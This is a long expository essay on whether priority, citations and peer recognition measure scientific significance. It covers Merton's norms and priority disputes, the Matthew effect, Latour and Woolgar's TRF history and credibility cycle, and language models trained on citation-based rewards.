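# Priority, citations and peer credit as measures of scientific significance

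## Scientific significance and the credit used to measure it

Scientific significance is how much a result matters for knowledge or for people, regardless of who found it or how well known it is. Funders want to pay for significant work, universities want to hire the people who do it, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want to build systems that propose it. None of them can observe significance when they have to decide. A grant panel meets before the experiment is done, and the consequences of a published paper may take decades to appear. They therefore usually judge significance by credit, which they can observe. Credit is the recognition that other scientists give for a contribution, such as citations, prizes, professorships, good reviews, or a theorem named after its discoverer.

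Universities openly use credit to assess researchers. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. They estimated that 92% of policies assess research output with quantitative measures and 69% take awards into account. Only 27% mention citations, but researchers report that evaluations rely on them more heavily. In a Springer Nature survey, *How are researchers currently assessed?*, 55% of working researchers said that evaluations of their work rest mostly or entirely on metrics, and 85% of those who answered a related question listed publication metrics such as citations among the indicators. Committees may well look up citation counts even when their written policies don't mention them.

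Funders have a harder task, because a proposal has earned no credit yet. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, score the importance of a project from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). NIH (2025) summarizes this criterion as "Should it be done?" Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers also give an overall score for how likely the project is to exert "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field, so they are forecasting influence, which is close to forecasting credit. In January 2025, reviewers stopped scoring the applicants and their institution, and they now judge only whether their expertise and resources are sufficient for the work. NIH made the change to limit the effect of general scientific reputation.

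### What makes a result significant

Significance differs from truth, because most truths interest no one. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, gives the example of the endless facts about the contents and arrangement of his office. Significance also differs from novelty, since many new results are trivial, and NIH tells its reviewers that a project with no new concepts may still be critically important. It differs from fame too, because fame depends on who has heard of a result.

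Specialists in research evaluation make similar distinctions. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), academics usually define research quality as rigour, originality and significance, and tend to leave out citations. In 1983, Ben Martin and John Irvine distinguished between a paper's quality, importance and impact, in definitions given in *How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013). Quality is how well the research was done, importance is the paper's influence on the advance of knowledge, and impact is its actual influence on surrounding research at a given time. A paper in an obscure journal could have almost no impact for twenty years and still turn out to be important.

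Significance, then, can mean importance for later knowledge. According to an essay in *American Scientist*, the physicist Richard Feynman held that an important problem is one whose solution sheds unexpected light on other problems. This kind of importance can grow after publication. In *Credit History*, Gans and Murray (2013) give the example of Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who in April 2013 submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of consecutive prime numbers lie at most 70 million apart. By July other mathematicians had lowered the bound to 5,414, and Gans and Murray argue that each improvement made Zhang's result more significant.

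Significance can also mean practical value, as when a result cures a disease or feeds people. Much research has this kind of value only while it might lead to such a result. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, recalls that before the discovery of the bacillus that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, since the pattern might give a clue to the cause and the treatment. Once they had the bacillus, the question stopped mattering, though the answers to it were still true.

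The philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further and argues that significance always depends on somebody's interests. Magnus argues that the alternatives fail. Defining a significant truth as one that helps people discover further truths would include truths that help them catalogue trivia, and requiring the further truths to be significant too would make the definition circular. Counting truths does not help either, since most lines of enquiry could yield infinitely many. Kitcher compares science to map-making. A subway map and a topographic map of the same city can both be accurate, and which is better depends on what the map is for. On his account, scientific significance comes from practical aims and from natural curiosity, such as a child's fascination with a dinosaur skeleton. Brown finds curiosity too weak a basis for significance. Kitcher had dismissed grander aims for science by asking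 what would be so valuable about achieving them, and Brown replies that the same question applies to the things people happen to be curious about.

If Kitcher is right, significance is always value by some chosen standard, which limits what the judgement of peers can establish. Scientists are experts on whether a result opens up their field, but *Science in a Democratic Society*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports Kitcher's view that no one is an expert on value judgements. Significance is still different from credit, even though it depends on a standard. If the standard is the number of deaths a result prevents, for example, citations of the paper don't change how well the result meets it.

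### Credit, priority and proxies

Gans and Murray quote the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who called a scientist's reputation among colleagues the "currency" of academic science. Each citation, a reference in one paper to an earlier one, adds a little to that reputation. Researchers disclose what they have found, and in return those who use it acknowledge them. Peer review is another source of credit. Before a journal publishes a paper, two or more of the authors' peers check it for errors and judge whether it deserves publication. Funders use a similar process for proposals.

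The priority rule is the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever made it first, with little or nothing for those who come second. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, trace its strict, winner-takes-all form to François Arago, secretary of the French Academy of Sciences in the first half of the nineteenth century. They divide the establishment of priority into two steps: disclosure, which makes the discovery public on a specific date, and validation, in which other scientists check the work and decide whether it is interesting. Validation can take years, and often takes longest for the most novel discoveries. In practice, credit is assigned less strictly than Arago's principle requires, and several groups often share it for one discovery. Alfred Russel Wallace conceived of natural selection independently, but most people associate it with Darwin because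 of the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*.

An evaluator who judges significance by citation count is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure. A proxy can be poor from the start, or it can start out good and become less reliable once people gain by raising it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the second case. If a university pays a bonus for every citation, its staff have a reason to cite themselves and one another, and the count can rise without any improvement in the science. Lim and colleagues make the general point that performance indicators "can become ends in themselves".

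Some institutions have responded by reading applicants' papers instead of counting them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes European hiring committees that ask each applicant for three papers and judge those, using the full publication list only as a sign of experience. This removes the reward for papers beyond the third, but the measure is then the committee's opinion, which is also a form of peer credit. In mathematics, papers are also becoming weaker evidence about the applicant, because AI systems now solve research problems. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges institutions to say immediately which mathematical activities they want to encourage, and then to reward those.

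### Why equal work earns unequal credit

Credit has several causes, and significance is one of them. As a rough picture:

credit = f(significance, timing, visibility, status, topic size, chance)

Timing affects credit because of the priority rule. Visibility matters because nobody cites a paper they have not come across, and widely read journals, as Vale and Hyman note, draw attention to what they print. Status matters because of what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, the tendency for eminent scientists to get more credit than others for comparable work. A large topic has more people who might cite a given paper. Chance accounts for the rest, including who happened to be at a talk.

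The use of AI to write papers may now be a further cause. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose a limited number of papers to cite. Models from different companies shared the same preferences, which the experimenters could predict from the papers' text and did not detect in human experts choosing from the same sets. The experiment covered one topic, so these preferences may not hold for others. If they do, AI-written papers will add to the credit of some work for reasons that its human readers do not share.

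The other causes of credit can give two equally significant papers very different citation counts. Suppose one paper describes a cheap field test for a wheat disease and another describes one for a cassava disease. The two tests would save the same amount of food for equally poor households, and biologists would learn as much from one as from the other. A thousand research groups work on the wheat disease and a hundred on the cassava disease. If one group in five cites the relevant paper, the wheat paper gets 200 citations and the cassava paper gets 20, before status or luck has any effect. Suppose also that the head of the wheat team is a well-known scientist who presents the test at a large congress, which brings another 100 citations. A rival of the cassava team posts a similar test eleven days before they do, and half of the groups that would have cited the cassava paper cite only the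 rival's, so the wheat paper ends up with 300 citations and the cassava paper with 10.

Some of this distortion shrinks when evaluators look at many papers together. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) argues that average citation counts can have some value even where the count for a single article does not. Averaging reduces random variation but not the effects of topic size or status, which push in the same direction every time, so a thousand cassava papers would on average be as far behind as one. *Applied Evaluative Informetrics* (2017) treats citation indicators as signs of attention, visibility or short-term impact. It also rejects defining quality by peer opinion: "Research quality is not what peers say it is, nor what citations measure."

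### Training models on credit

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers can then train it further on examples of a particular task, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers come closer to those in the examples. For tasks with no single right answer, they often add a reward model, which is trained to score outputs. The language model produces several answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the best-known version, the reward model learns from people who pick the answer they prefer from each pair.

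Citations can take the place of those people. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sampled about 100,000 computer science papers, divided each paper's citations by its age in years, and sorted the papers into five classes, from roughly a third of a citation a year or less up to 40 or more. A language model extracted each paper's research goal and central idea, leaving out the experimental results. Kale and colleagues trained a reward model on half of these papers to predict the citation class from the goal and the idea. It predicted the right class 48% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. They then trained a second model to propose ideas for a given goal, four at a time, and to favour those the reward model scored above the average of the four.

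No one ever told either model which ideas were significant. Kale and colleagues acknowledge this, calling citations a "noisy but scalable proxy". *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes an AI reviewer trained on citation-based rewards, also acknowledges this but defends using citations, arguing that they remain the most widely accepted quantitative measure of impact in AI research.

A model trained to predict credit might learn to recognize significance, the first cause in the picture above, and treat the other causes as noise. Or it might learn the whole mixture, including the advantage that wheat papers have over cassava papers. Its accuracy can't show which it has learned, because a model that had learned the mixture would also be accurate, and probably more so. Researchers can remove some causes by design. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to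 pick the more cited of two papers. It defines impact by expected citations, which removes chance, and pairs papers from the same field and year. The wheat and cassava papers would still be a legitimate pair, since both belong to plant pathology. Kale and colleagues warn that such a judge may respond to the popularity of a topic or the phrasing of an abstract.

The distinction matters in practice because predicted credit is already used as a measure. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the central insights of future papers. Part of its evidence is that Tong and colleagues' judge preferred the trained model's output to the untrained version's in 68% of comparisons. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge the value of papers in six disciplines. Its correct answers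 come from an index in which citations count for 29.5%, the standing of the journal for 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team for 10.1%. Gao and colleagues set all seven weights in the index by how well each component helped to predict citations or journal standing in a sample of 998 quantum physics papers. Credit therefore enters the index twice, as a component and as the basis for the weights. Goodhart's law is a real concern for a model trained against such a score, because the training consists entirely of raising the score. If the score favours popular topics, the model will drift towards them.

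No single case can settle what a predictor of credit learns, because the data don't include significance itself. The ten cases here therefore provide different kinds of evidence. The sociologists Merton, Bruno Latour, Steve Woolgar and Pierre Bourdieu explain why scientists want recognition and what they do with it. Formal models, a 2026 dispute over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and races between laboratories show the effects of the priority rule. In protein crystallography, researchers can also grade a result without knowing who got the credit. Citation counts, the disruption index (a score for whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on) and machine learning benchmark records are proxies that have been used long enough to have a record of failures. Language models trained on review scores, citations and journal rank are the most direct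 test, because their developers trained them on credit.

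## Merton's account of priority disputes and recognition

Robert Merton gave the best-known argument that credit follows significance. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he argued that scientists own very little of what they discover. Anyone may use a published finding, and its discoverer keeps only the recognition and esteem it brings. Merton added that if science works tolerably well, that recognition is "roughly commensurate with the significance" of the contribution. He offered no measurements to support this, and much of his later work concerns how scientists compete for recognition and sometimes misdirect it.

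### Why scientists fight over priority

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton collected disputes from three centuries of science over who made a discovery first. The most famous was between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Newton invented it earlier, but Leibniz published first, and their supporters traded accusations of theft. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970), Merton recounts how Newton, as president of the Royal Society, appointed a committee to judge the dispute, packed it with his own supporters and directed its work. Newton also wrote the anonymous preface to the second published report on the dispute, in which he included the legal maxim that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause.

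Merton argued that vanity cannot be the main cause of priority disputes, even if Newton's conduct looks like vanity, because modest people get into them too. In the 1780s the chemist Henry Cavendish and the engineer James Watt both claimed to have discovered that water is a compound and not an element. Cavendish was painfully shy, and Watt was normally slow to press any claim. Charles Darwin was ashamed of caring about priority. When Wallace sent him a paper on natural selection in 1858, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that his feelings on the matter were "trumpery". The next day he wrote that it seemed hard to lose his priority of many years' standing, and a few days later that it was miserable of him to care.

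Merton's other evidence is that people often fight for somebody else's priority. In the water dispute, according to the 1957 paper, colleagues such as Joseph Priestley drew the two reluctant principals into the quarrel. Friends of the chemist William Wollaston, not Wollaston himself, accused the young Michael Faraday of taking credit for his work on electromagnetic rotation. These bystanders had little to gain, so Merton read their indignation as a sign that someone had broken a moral rule of the scientific community.

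The bystanders who joined priority disputes are weaker evidence against personal vanity as the cause than the modest discoverers who did. Newton's defenders included young mathematicians and astronomers he had gathered around him, and Merton himself says that group loyalty and national feeling inflamed many disputes. Still, personal vanity does not explain why even partisans would fight over priority in particular.

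Merton traced priority disputes to the norms of science. The goal of science is to extend reliable knowledge, and only original contributions do that, so scientists learn to prize originality. They also learn that they must publish, since a secret finding adds nothing to what others know. Once they publish a finding, recognition is the only property they have left in it, and because recognition rewards originality, it goes to whoever was first. A scientist who loses priority therefore loses the main reward for the work. The loss also hurts because few scientists are certain that their work is good, and they rely on colleagues they respect to tell them. The biologist T. H. Huxley, elected to the Royal Society at 26, thought that honours were useful only as a cure for fits of self-doubt.

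Researchers have not always published their results in exchange for recognition. In the seventeenth century, many kept their results secret to protect them, and Robert Boyle complained of "philosophical robbery" from his unpublished manuscripts. Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, offered authors like Boyle very fast printing, which put their priority on record. On Merton's account, the priority rule helped persuade scientists to share what they knew.

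### The four norms and the rewards

Merton described the moral rules of science as four norms, which he inferred from what scientists wrote about their work, what they did and what made them indignant. Storer, in his *Introduction* to a 1973 collection of Merton's papers, traces the norms partly to the Nazi campaign against "non-Aryan science" in the 1930s, which drew attention to the conditions under which science can lose its independence.

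Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of its author's nationality, religion or rank, and to open scientific careers to anyone with the ability. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means that findings belong to everyone and that their discoverer must disclose them. Merton meant disinterestedness as a feature of the institution, not of individual scientists, as Hillmert (2021) points out in *Normative Structure of Social Science*. Scientists may want fame as much as anyone, but they answer to expert colleagues who can check their results, so it is usually in their interest to behave as if they cared only about the truth. Organized scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined a claim by empirical and logical criteria.

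The rewards for living up to these norms form a hierarchy. Eponymy, the practice of naming things after people, is at the top. A few scientists, such as Newton and Darwin, have whole eras named after them, and others are known as the father of a discipline. More have given their names to a law, a constant or a comet. Prizes, medals and membership of academies rank below eponymy and go to more people, but still only to a small minority. Most scientists receive their recognition through citations, which colleagues have a duty to give when they use someone's work.

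Even when judges choose well, prizes are a poor measure of who deserves them because too few are awarded. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), calls this problem the "41st chair", after the French Academy, which has only forty seats and never elected Descartes, Pascal or Proust. Nobel Prizes are also limited in number. Merton thought that the Nobel judges had seldom honoured poor work, but they left out Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, who showed that genes are made of DNA. A Nobel Prize is therefore good evidence that a scientist did important work, but not having one is almost no evidence that they didn't. Scientists passed over in a decade rich in discoveries may have done better work than those who won in a decade with fewer.

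### Multiple discoveries

Merton called a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple", and one that only a single person or team makes a "singleton". Sociologists had compiled a list of about 150 multiples by 1922. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton claimed that all discoveries are multiples in principle. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of the argument, singletons are multiples that someone forestalled. Once one team publishes, its rivals drop the problem, so there is no record that they were about to make the same discovery.

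Some discoveries were repeated because the first discoverer had not announced them. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other scientists later made the same discoveries independently. Merton also pointed out that scientists hurry because they expect someone else to make the same discovery. The mathematician Norbert Wiener knew that he was racing a French rival, Georges Bouligand, and sent off a short note for publication one day after Bouligand had submitted his results to the French Academy in a sealed envelope.

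With Elinor Barber, Merton examined 264 multiples in detail. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more, including two with nine. Discoverers or their allies strenuously contested priority in 92% of the multiples before 1700, 72% in the eighteenth century, about the same share in the first half of the nineteenth, 59% in the second half, and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought disputes became less common because, as fields grew, scientists came to expect others to make the same discoveries and no longer assumed that a rival must have stolen theirs.

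The direction of that trend is more believable than its size. The figure for the period before 1700 rests on only 36 cases. Quarrels also leave letters and pamphlets behind, so historians are more likely to know about an early multiple if people fought over it.

The counts do less to support Merton's claim that all discoveries are multiples in principle. As Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*, lists of examples show only that several people can make the same discovery, not how often they do. The argument about forestalled rivals lets Merton count any singleton as a multiple that someone cut short, so no singleton could refute his claim. A fair test needs a record of who was working on a problem before anyone solved it.

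If Merton was even partly right, the significance of a result can be much greater than the contribution of the person who found it. Suppose a second team would have found the same result a year later. The first team's contribution is then the value of having it a year sooner, although the result may matter for centuries. Yet under the priority rule, a team that wins by eleven days gets the same credit as one that wins by twenty years.

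In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) suggests that great scientists still matter because each does the work of many lesser ones. Others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a group of them to make them all. His best example, from the 1961 paper, is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Between them, 30 other people, several of them great scientists themselves, made the same 32 discoveries.

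Merton also used multiple independent discoveries to defend putting several teams on one problem, which funders often regard as waste. We seldom learn how many teams tried and failed, so a discovery that looks inevitable might not have happened with fewer people working on it. A second discovery of the same result also helps to confirm it and makes other scientists less likely to overlook it. Merton thought there must be a best number of teams for a given problem, beyond which another adds too little, but he did not know how to calculate it.

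A simple example shows the shape of the problem. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of solving a problem within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* teams solves it is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20% for one team, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A sixth team raises the chance by about 6.6 percentage points and an eleventh by about 2.1. Whether the eleventh team is worth its cost depends on how much the solution matters and what else the team could do. The team itself has a different question to answer, which is how likely it is to come first.

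### The Matthew effect

Many of the Nobel laureates whom the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed in the United States had noticed the Matthew effect in their own careers. Merton named it after the line in Matthew's gospel about more being given to those who already have. He later wrote that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a co-author of the 1968 paper.

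The laureates described two situations in which famous scientists get too much of the credit. In the first, a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, and readers remember the famous name. One laureate said that if his name came first, people took his co-authors for technicians, and if it came last, they gave him the credit anyway. In the second, scientists of unequal rank make the same discovery independently. A physicist recalled that early in his career he was irritated when an idea he had also worked out was credited to a famous man. By the time of the interview, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

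Merton thought this unfairness might have a use. Scientists can read very little of what their colleagues publish. One study found that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers can use well-known names to choose what to read, so a famous author can help an important finding spread, even while depriving a junior co-author of credit. This is a benefit only if famous names usually appear on the better papers, and it can leave a significant paper by an unknown author unread.

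Merton reported some evidence that the system works. Stephen and Jonathan Cole had found that American physicists gained more recognition for the quality of their work than for its quantity. But the Coles measured quality by citations, so they had in effect compared one form of credit with another. Diana Crane's findings were less reassuring, since highly productive scientists at a major university gained recognition more often than equally productive ones at a lesser university.

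The laureates' memories cannot show how large the effect is, although they had no obvious reason to exaggerate something that benefited them. Measuring it requires a change in an author's status while the work stays the same. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, studied leading biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as "Investigators", a prestigious and generously funded post. They compared papers these scientists had published before their appointment with closely matched papers by scientists whom the institute had not appointed. The appointment could not have improved a paper already in print, so extra citations afterwards would point to the author's new status. The appointed scientists' papers did gain extra citations, but the effect was small and short-lived. It was larger where readers had more reason to be unsure of a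 paper's quality, and for scientists who had lower standing before the appointment.

Status made far more difference in an experiment on peer review. For *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. All reviewers received the same text, but the names shown on it varied. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

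The results are compatible because Azoulay and colleagues studied papers that had already passed review, by scientists who were already successful, whereas Huber and colleagues studied the stage at which a paper can be rejected. Huber and colleagues used one manuscript in one field, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Universalism forbids reviewers from using an author's name as evidence, even on the grounds that a laureate is less likely to have made a mistake. When reviewers do use it, their scores partly measure the author's earlier success. Researchers can run the same test on AI reviewers by changing the name on a manuscript.

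Merton observed that recognition also brings eminent scientists better facilities, which improve their chances of making the next discovery. Some of their later credit may then be deserved because their work is better, even if they got the facilities through luck or through credit that was earlier misallocated. Neither experiment measures this slower effect.

### Secrecy, haste and fraud

Merton thought that the rewards that encourage discovery also encourage misconduct. A scientist who fears a rival has a reason to hide early results, although the norm of common ownership requires openness. Once the results look publishable, the scientist has a reason to rush them into print. When lightning killed the physicist Georg Richmann, the Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled its general meeting. His colleague Mikhail Lomonosov still asked to present his own paper on electricity so that it would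 not "lose novelty", and the Academy's president arranged a special meeting for him.

In 1942 Merton wrote of the "virtual absence" of fraud from science, which he attributed to checking by other experts rather than to any special honesty among scientists. By 1957 he was treating fraud as an extreme and rare response to the pressure to be original. He also drew on Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century description of milder offences, such as "cooking", in which a researcher makes many observations and reports only the ones that agree. Merton's explanation for the rarity of fraud depends on scientists checking each other's results. They may check less than he assumed if they are rewarded much more for new findings than for checking old ones.

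Merton also warned more generally that rewards can replace the motive they were supposed to support, so that a scientist who wanted recognition for advancing knowledge ends up wanting only the recognition. Goodhart's law describes a related effect, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, but Merton was concerned with the effect on the scientist. He thought the desire for recognition and the desire to advance knowledge coincide when recognition goes to those who make fundamental contributions, though by his own account of prizes and famous names, it often doesn't go to them.

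Scientists are also supposed to be humble, which makes them reluctant to admit that they care about priority. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography states that its subject had no interest in priority, a priority dispute will probably follow within a few pages. A biography of the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot states that he never thought of claiming priority, but about thirty pages later it describes him claiming priority for the idea of isolating patients with hysteria.

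### Objections to the norms

Merton does not always make clear whether his norms describe what scientists do or prescribe what they ought to do. Gobatie (1985), in *Merton's normative structure and the contemporary scientific enterprise*, objects that Merton uses "norm" in both senses. If the norms are descriptions, every biased reviewer and secretive laboratory is evidence against them.

Ian Mitroff argued that science also has norms opposite to Merton's. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he repeatedly interviewed 42 scientists who studied the rocks brought back from the Moon. Many thought a good scientist needs a strong emotional commitment to his own ideas, and some defended secrecy as a sensible way to protect their work. The scientists their colleagues considered most attached to their own theories were also among the most highly rated.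 Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm, and that science needs both. A researcher who gave up every unpopular hypothesis at the first bad result would abandon some good ones.

Merton could accept much of this. He had argued in 1963 that scientists face conflicting demands, such as originality and humility, and feel torn between them. He also had an answer to the charge that scientists break the norms. During the First World War, German, French and British scientists dismissed one another's work on national grounds, and each side accused the other of bias. Bias is a serious accusation only among people who believe that nationality should not matter, so the quarrel showed that they accepted universalism. This is a good reply, but if a norm is supported both when scientists obey it and when they break it while condemning others for doing so, and its opposite may be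 a norm too, the theory no longer predicts much about what scientists will do.

Michael Mulkay interpreted the indignation differently. In *Norms and Ideology in Science* (1976), he argued that scientists use the norms as a vocabulary for justifying themselves and criticizing others, and choose whichever principle suits the occasion. A group that delays publication can say it is checking its results carefully, while its rivals can accuse it of secrecy. Scientists also appeal to the norms when they ask governments for money and independence. On this view, Merton mistook scientists' favourable account of themselves for the rules that govern their behaviour.

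Mulkay's argument does not show that the norms are empty, because rhetoric of this kind works only if some people care about openness or impartiality. His more serious objection is to Merton's claim that science rewards those who live up to its norms. Mulkay found little sign that conforming to most of them affects who gets recognition. Scientists get it for supplying information that their colleagues value, whether or not they were open, disinterested or fair. If he is right, the reviewers who favoured Smith's name over Inoua's had little reason to expect that they would lose recognition for it.

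## Latour, Woolgar and Bourdieu on credit as credibility and capital

Mulkay argued that scientists earn recognition by supplying information that their colleagues value, but this leaves open why colleagues value it. The French philosopher Bruno Latour looked for the answer by watching scientists at work. From 1975 he spent two years at the Salk Institute in California, in Roger Guillemin's laboratory, which studied brain hormones. He wrote up what he saw with the English sociologist Steve Woolgar. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) treat recognition as one stage in a process by which scientists gain the means to do more research. Their main historical example is the discovery that had established Guillemin's reputation.

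### How the structure of TRF became a fact

The brain uses thyrotropin releasing factor (TRF) to make the pituitary gland release the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. By 1962 endocrinologists largely agreed that the brain controlled this hormone but did not know what substance it used. They extracted TRF from the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that contains very little of it. One textbook put the yield at 1 milligram from several tons of tissue.

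Physiologists could use impure extracts to study what TRF did. Guillemin decided to determine its chemical structure, which required far more tissue and much purer samples. In a 1963 review he set out fourteen criteria that a substance had to meet to be accepted as a new releasing factor. He had good reason to be strict, since many reported discoveries in the field had proved false, and one scientist had compared the evidence for such substances to that for the Loch Ness monster. But only a large team with expensive equipment could meet the criteria.

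Most of the competition disappeared. In Japan, Schibuzawa had already claimed to have isolated TRF and had published a list of its amino acids. Critics went through his papers word by word. He published nothing new after 1962 and eventually left research. In Prague, Schreiber realised he needed 20,000 hypothalami, not 200, and he had to wait half a year for radioactive iodine. A chemist working in England for Geoffrey Harris, one of the founders of the field, gave up because his group could not match American funding.

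Latour and Woolgar argue that Schibuzawa's work became wrong when Guillemin changed what counted as proof, and they point out that later research confirmed most of his results. The exception was his list of amino acids, an error that might have stood under looser rules. Guillemin's criteria kept out rivals and also made errors harder to publish. The history of TRF does not show how much each effect contributed to the criteria's acceptance.

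Guillemin's remaining rival was Andrew Schally, who had once worked in his laboratory. In 1966 Schally's group found that its TRF contained three amino acids in equal proportions, which made up 30% of its weight. That year Guillemin's group reported that enzymes that normally destroy peptides (short chains of amino acids) had failed to destroy TRF, and suggested that it might not be a simple peptide. Schally believed Guillemin over his own data. He tested eight synthetic compounds made from the three amino acids, found that none was active, and concluded that the unidentified 70% of the molecule must be essential. Latour and Woolgar write that he would have found the structure in 1966 if he had not believed Guillemin. When they asked him about it ten years later, he said that he had found the structure in 1966, but he also said, "We believed Guillemin".

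By the end of 1968 NIH had spent heavily on the field and seen few results. It summoned the researchers to a meeting in Tucson in January 1969 and threatened to withdraw their funding. Roger Burgus, Guillemin's chemist, reported there that the same three amino acids made up 80% of the weight of his latest sample. TRF was probably a peptide after all, and Schally went back to work on it.

The two groups still had to find the order of the amino acids and how the ends of the chain were modified. By July, Burgus had a synthetic compound that behaved almost exactly like natural TRF, but because of the slight differences he wrote that TRF was something else. About two months later, Schally's collaborator Karl Folkers submitted a paper declaring that TRF was this compound. Guillemin's group thought that Folkers had no better proof than they did and had been less cautious. Burgus held out for mass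 spectrometry, which identifies a molecule from the masses of its fragments. In September he obtained a spectrum of natural TRF that nobody in the field could distinguish from that of the synthetic compound. Scientists who had said that TRF was "like" the compound began to say that it was the compound.

Latour and Woolgar call this the construction of a fact. They accept that the fact is solid, but they explain its solidity by how much it would take to dispute it. In a note on the mass spectrometer, they write that it is "no more truthful" than the method Folkers had relied on, only more powerful. Yet they also say it was powerful because it ruled out almost every other explanation of the results. That is an ordinary reason to think a method is more likely to give the right answer.

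Other scientists gave the two groups almost equal credit, as measured by citations, and this infuriated both groups. A member of Schally's group complained that Guillemin's had got half the credit despite finishing last. A member of Guillemin's group said that Schally's had got half without having done anything.

### Credibility and the credibility cycle

The scientists whom Latour observed talked about credit almost every day, as something they could share, steal, accumulate or waste. But when he and Woolgar asked twenty of them why they had come to the laboratory, or why they had chosen a problem or a method, none mentioned it. They brought up credit when discussing the past, but seldom when discussing their data or plans. Merton would have said that scientists are embarrassed to admit wanting recognition. That may be part of the explanation, but embarrassment didn't stop these scientists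 from talking about credit at other times. Latour and Woolgar suspected that some of this talk was for their benefit, because people expect sociologists to want gossip.

They therefore separated two meanings of credit. Credit as reward is recognition, such as a prize, for past work. Credibility is a scientist's ability to go on doing science, which depends on whether colleagues, employers and funders believe the next piece of work will be good.

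Latour and Woolgar describe a researcher, whom they call Dietrich, who had a great deal of credibility but very little reward. After a medical degree, he chose to train in Munich rather than Bern because Munich was more prestigious. He then worked on a brain enzyme that few people studied. Others had purified it 1,000-fold and called it pure, but he purified it 30,000-fold and showed that it still wasn't. This earned him a position and later a fellowship at the Salk Institute, where he moved into peptides just as German universities were looking for peptide specialists. After ten years he had no awards and fewer than eight citations a year, but institutions in Germany were offering him laboratory space, technicians and independence. An evaluator who looked only at his citations would have underestimated his credibility with those institutions.

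Latour and Woolgar describe careers like this one as a credibility cycle:

recognition → grants → equipment → data → arguments → papers → recognition

A funder gives a scientist a grant because the scientist's earlier work suggests that the money will produce results. The scientist uses it to buy equipment and pay technicians to produce data. If the data are clear enough to survive criticism, they support an argument, which the scientist publishes in a paper. Colleagues who find that they can rely on the paper come to trust its author, and their trust helps the author win the next grant.

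Scientists plan for the whole cycle at once. A senior researcher who had put money and time into one substance said he would fire a colleague, Ray, if Ray could not produce a working test for it, since without the test there would be no data and no paper. An older scientist told a younger one that his readings were too close to background noise to convince "good people". He was judging the data and its likely audience together. Credibility can also fade with time. A scientist who was leaving for a teaching job thought his best chance of returning to research would come after a year, when his current papers had appeared, and that waiting another year would ruin it.

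Latour and Woolgar also use the cycle to explain why scientists read one another. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom had compared publication to an exchange of gifts, in which a scientist gives colleagues a finding and expects recognition in return. Latour and Woolgar thought this made research sound too polite. Their counterexample comes from diabetes, in which two hormones, insulin and glucagon, affect blood sugar. Clinicians could not study insulin properly because they could not suppress glucagon. Then researchers in an unrelated field isolated somatostatin, which does suppress it. A clinician who heard about somatostatin would rush to use it, and might not cite the paper. The clinician values the information for the experiments it makes possible, and gives little thought to recognizing whoever supplied it.

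This is close to Feynman's idea that an important result sheds light on other problems, but it also depends on people being ready to use the result. A finding that would help a field with no money or laboratories would have little value in this market, however many patients would benefit.

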